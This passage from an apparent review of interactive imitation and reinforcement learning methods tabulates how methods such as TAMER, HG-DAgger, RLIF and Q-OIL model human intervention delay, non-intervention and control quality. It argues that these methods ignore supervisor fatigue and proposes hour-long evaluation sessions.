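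A person also still has to be ready to take over for safety. The 0.77% is the share of steps that people controlled and doesn't include the time they spent watching. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task, and in towel folding the human controlled none of the steps. People miss the most when they watch for long periods with almost nothing to do, so reducing interventions could make the remaining ones less reliable.

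The agent can help in the supervisor's place, but its interventions reveal nothing new about what people want, because it is pursuing a task reward that someone has already written.

### Human limits that the methods leave out

The methods make very different assumptions about the person. The table also includes MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of when people intervene.

| Method | Delay | Non-intervention | Quality of human control |
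|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Typically 0.2 to 0.8 s | Learns from the scores people give | No corrections, only scores |
| COACH | A fixed delay plus a fading trace | Changes nothing | No corrections, only scores |
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Ignored | Good enough to copy |
| Spencer and colleagues | A short fixed window | Approval | Good enough to copy |
| Wu and colleagues | None, with a penalty at the takeover | No penalty | Variable, so better-looking actions count more |
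| RLIF | None, with a penalty just before the takeover | No penalty | May be poor |
| Peng and colleagues | Compares actions only during the takeover | Acceptable behaviour | Optimal |
| MILE | None | The robot's action was good enough, given the effort of intervening | Expert, with some errors |
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | Reported by the expert in four levels | Cost stayed below the expert's threshold | Optimal |
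| Q-OIL | Not estimated | No bonus | Often poor |
| *UniIntervene++* | Not estimated | Not used as evidence | Stored as demonstrations |

None of these methods accounts for how long the supervisor has been watching or how rare faults have become. Learning from Delayed Interventions would be the easiest to adapt. Zhu and colleagues already raised the target threshold as the machine improved, to imitate growing trust. A designer could also raise it for quiet segments late in a long session. A quiet segment with a threshold of 1 can be compared with any interrupted segment, but one with a threshold of 3 can be compared only with those labelled 3 or 4. A quiet segment after an hour of watching would then support fewer conclusions than one in the first five minutes.

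A higher threshold would not account for lapses, though, because someone who has fallen asleep misses even the most serious fault. Like MILE, the method would need a separate probability that the person notices the fault.

The methods that copy the human also do not allow for unsteady control just after a takeover. Learning from Delayed Interventions gives every step under human control a cost of zero, including the first few seconds, when a driver may still be overcorrecting. Q-OIL is less affected because it copies corrections only weakly, but it still treats the first second of control the same as the thirtieth.

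The experiments so far would not reveal most of these problems. Many used simulated supervisors that never tire. Peng and colleagues' training sessions with real people lasted 15 minutes, and Luo and colleagues' peg task took 20, with the supervisor stepping in repeatedly. A stricter test would have people spend an hour or more supervising a machine that rarely fails, with known faults planted throughout, and compare what each method learns from the beginning and end of the session.
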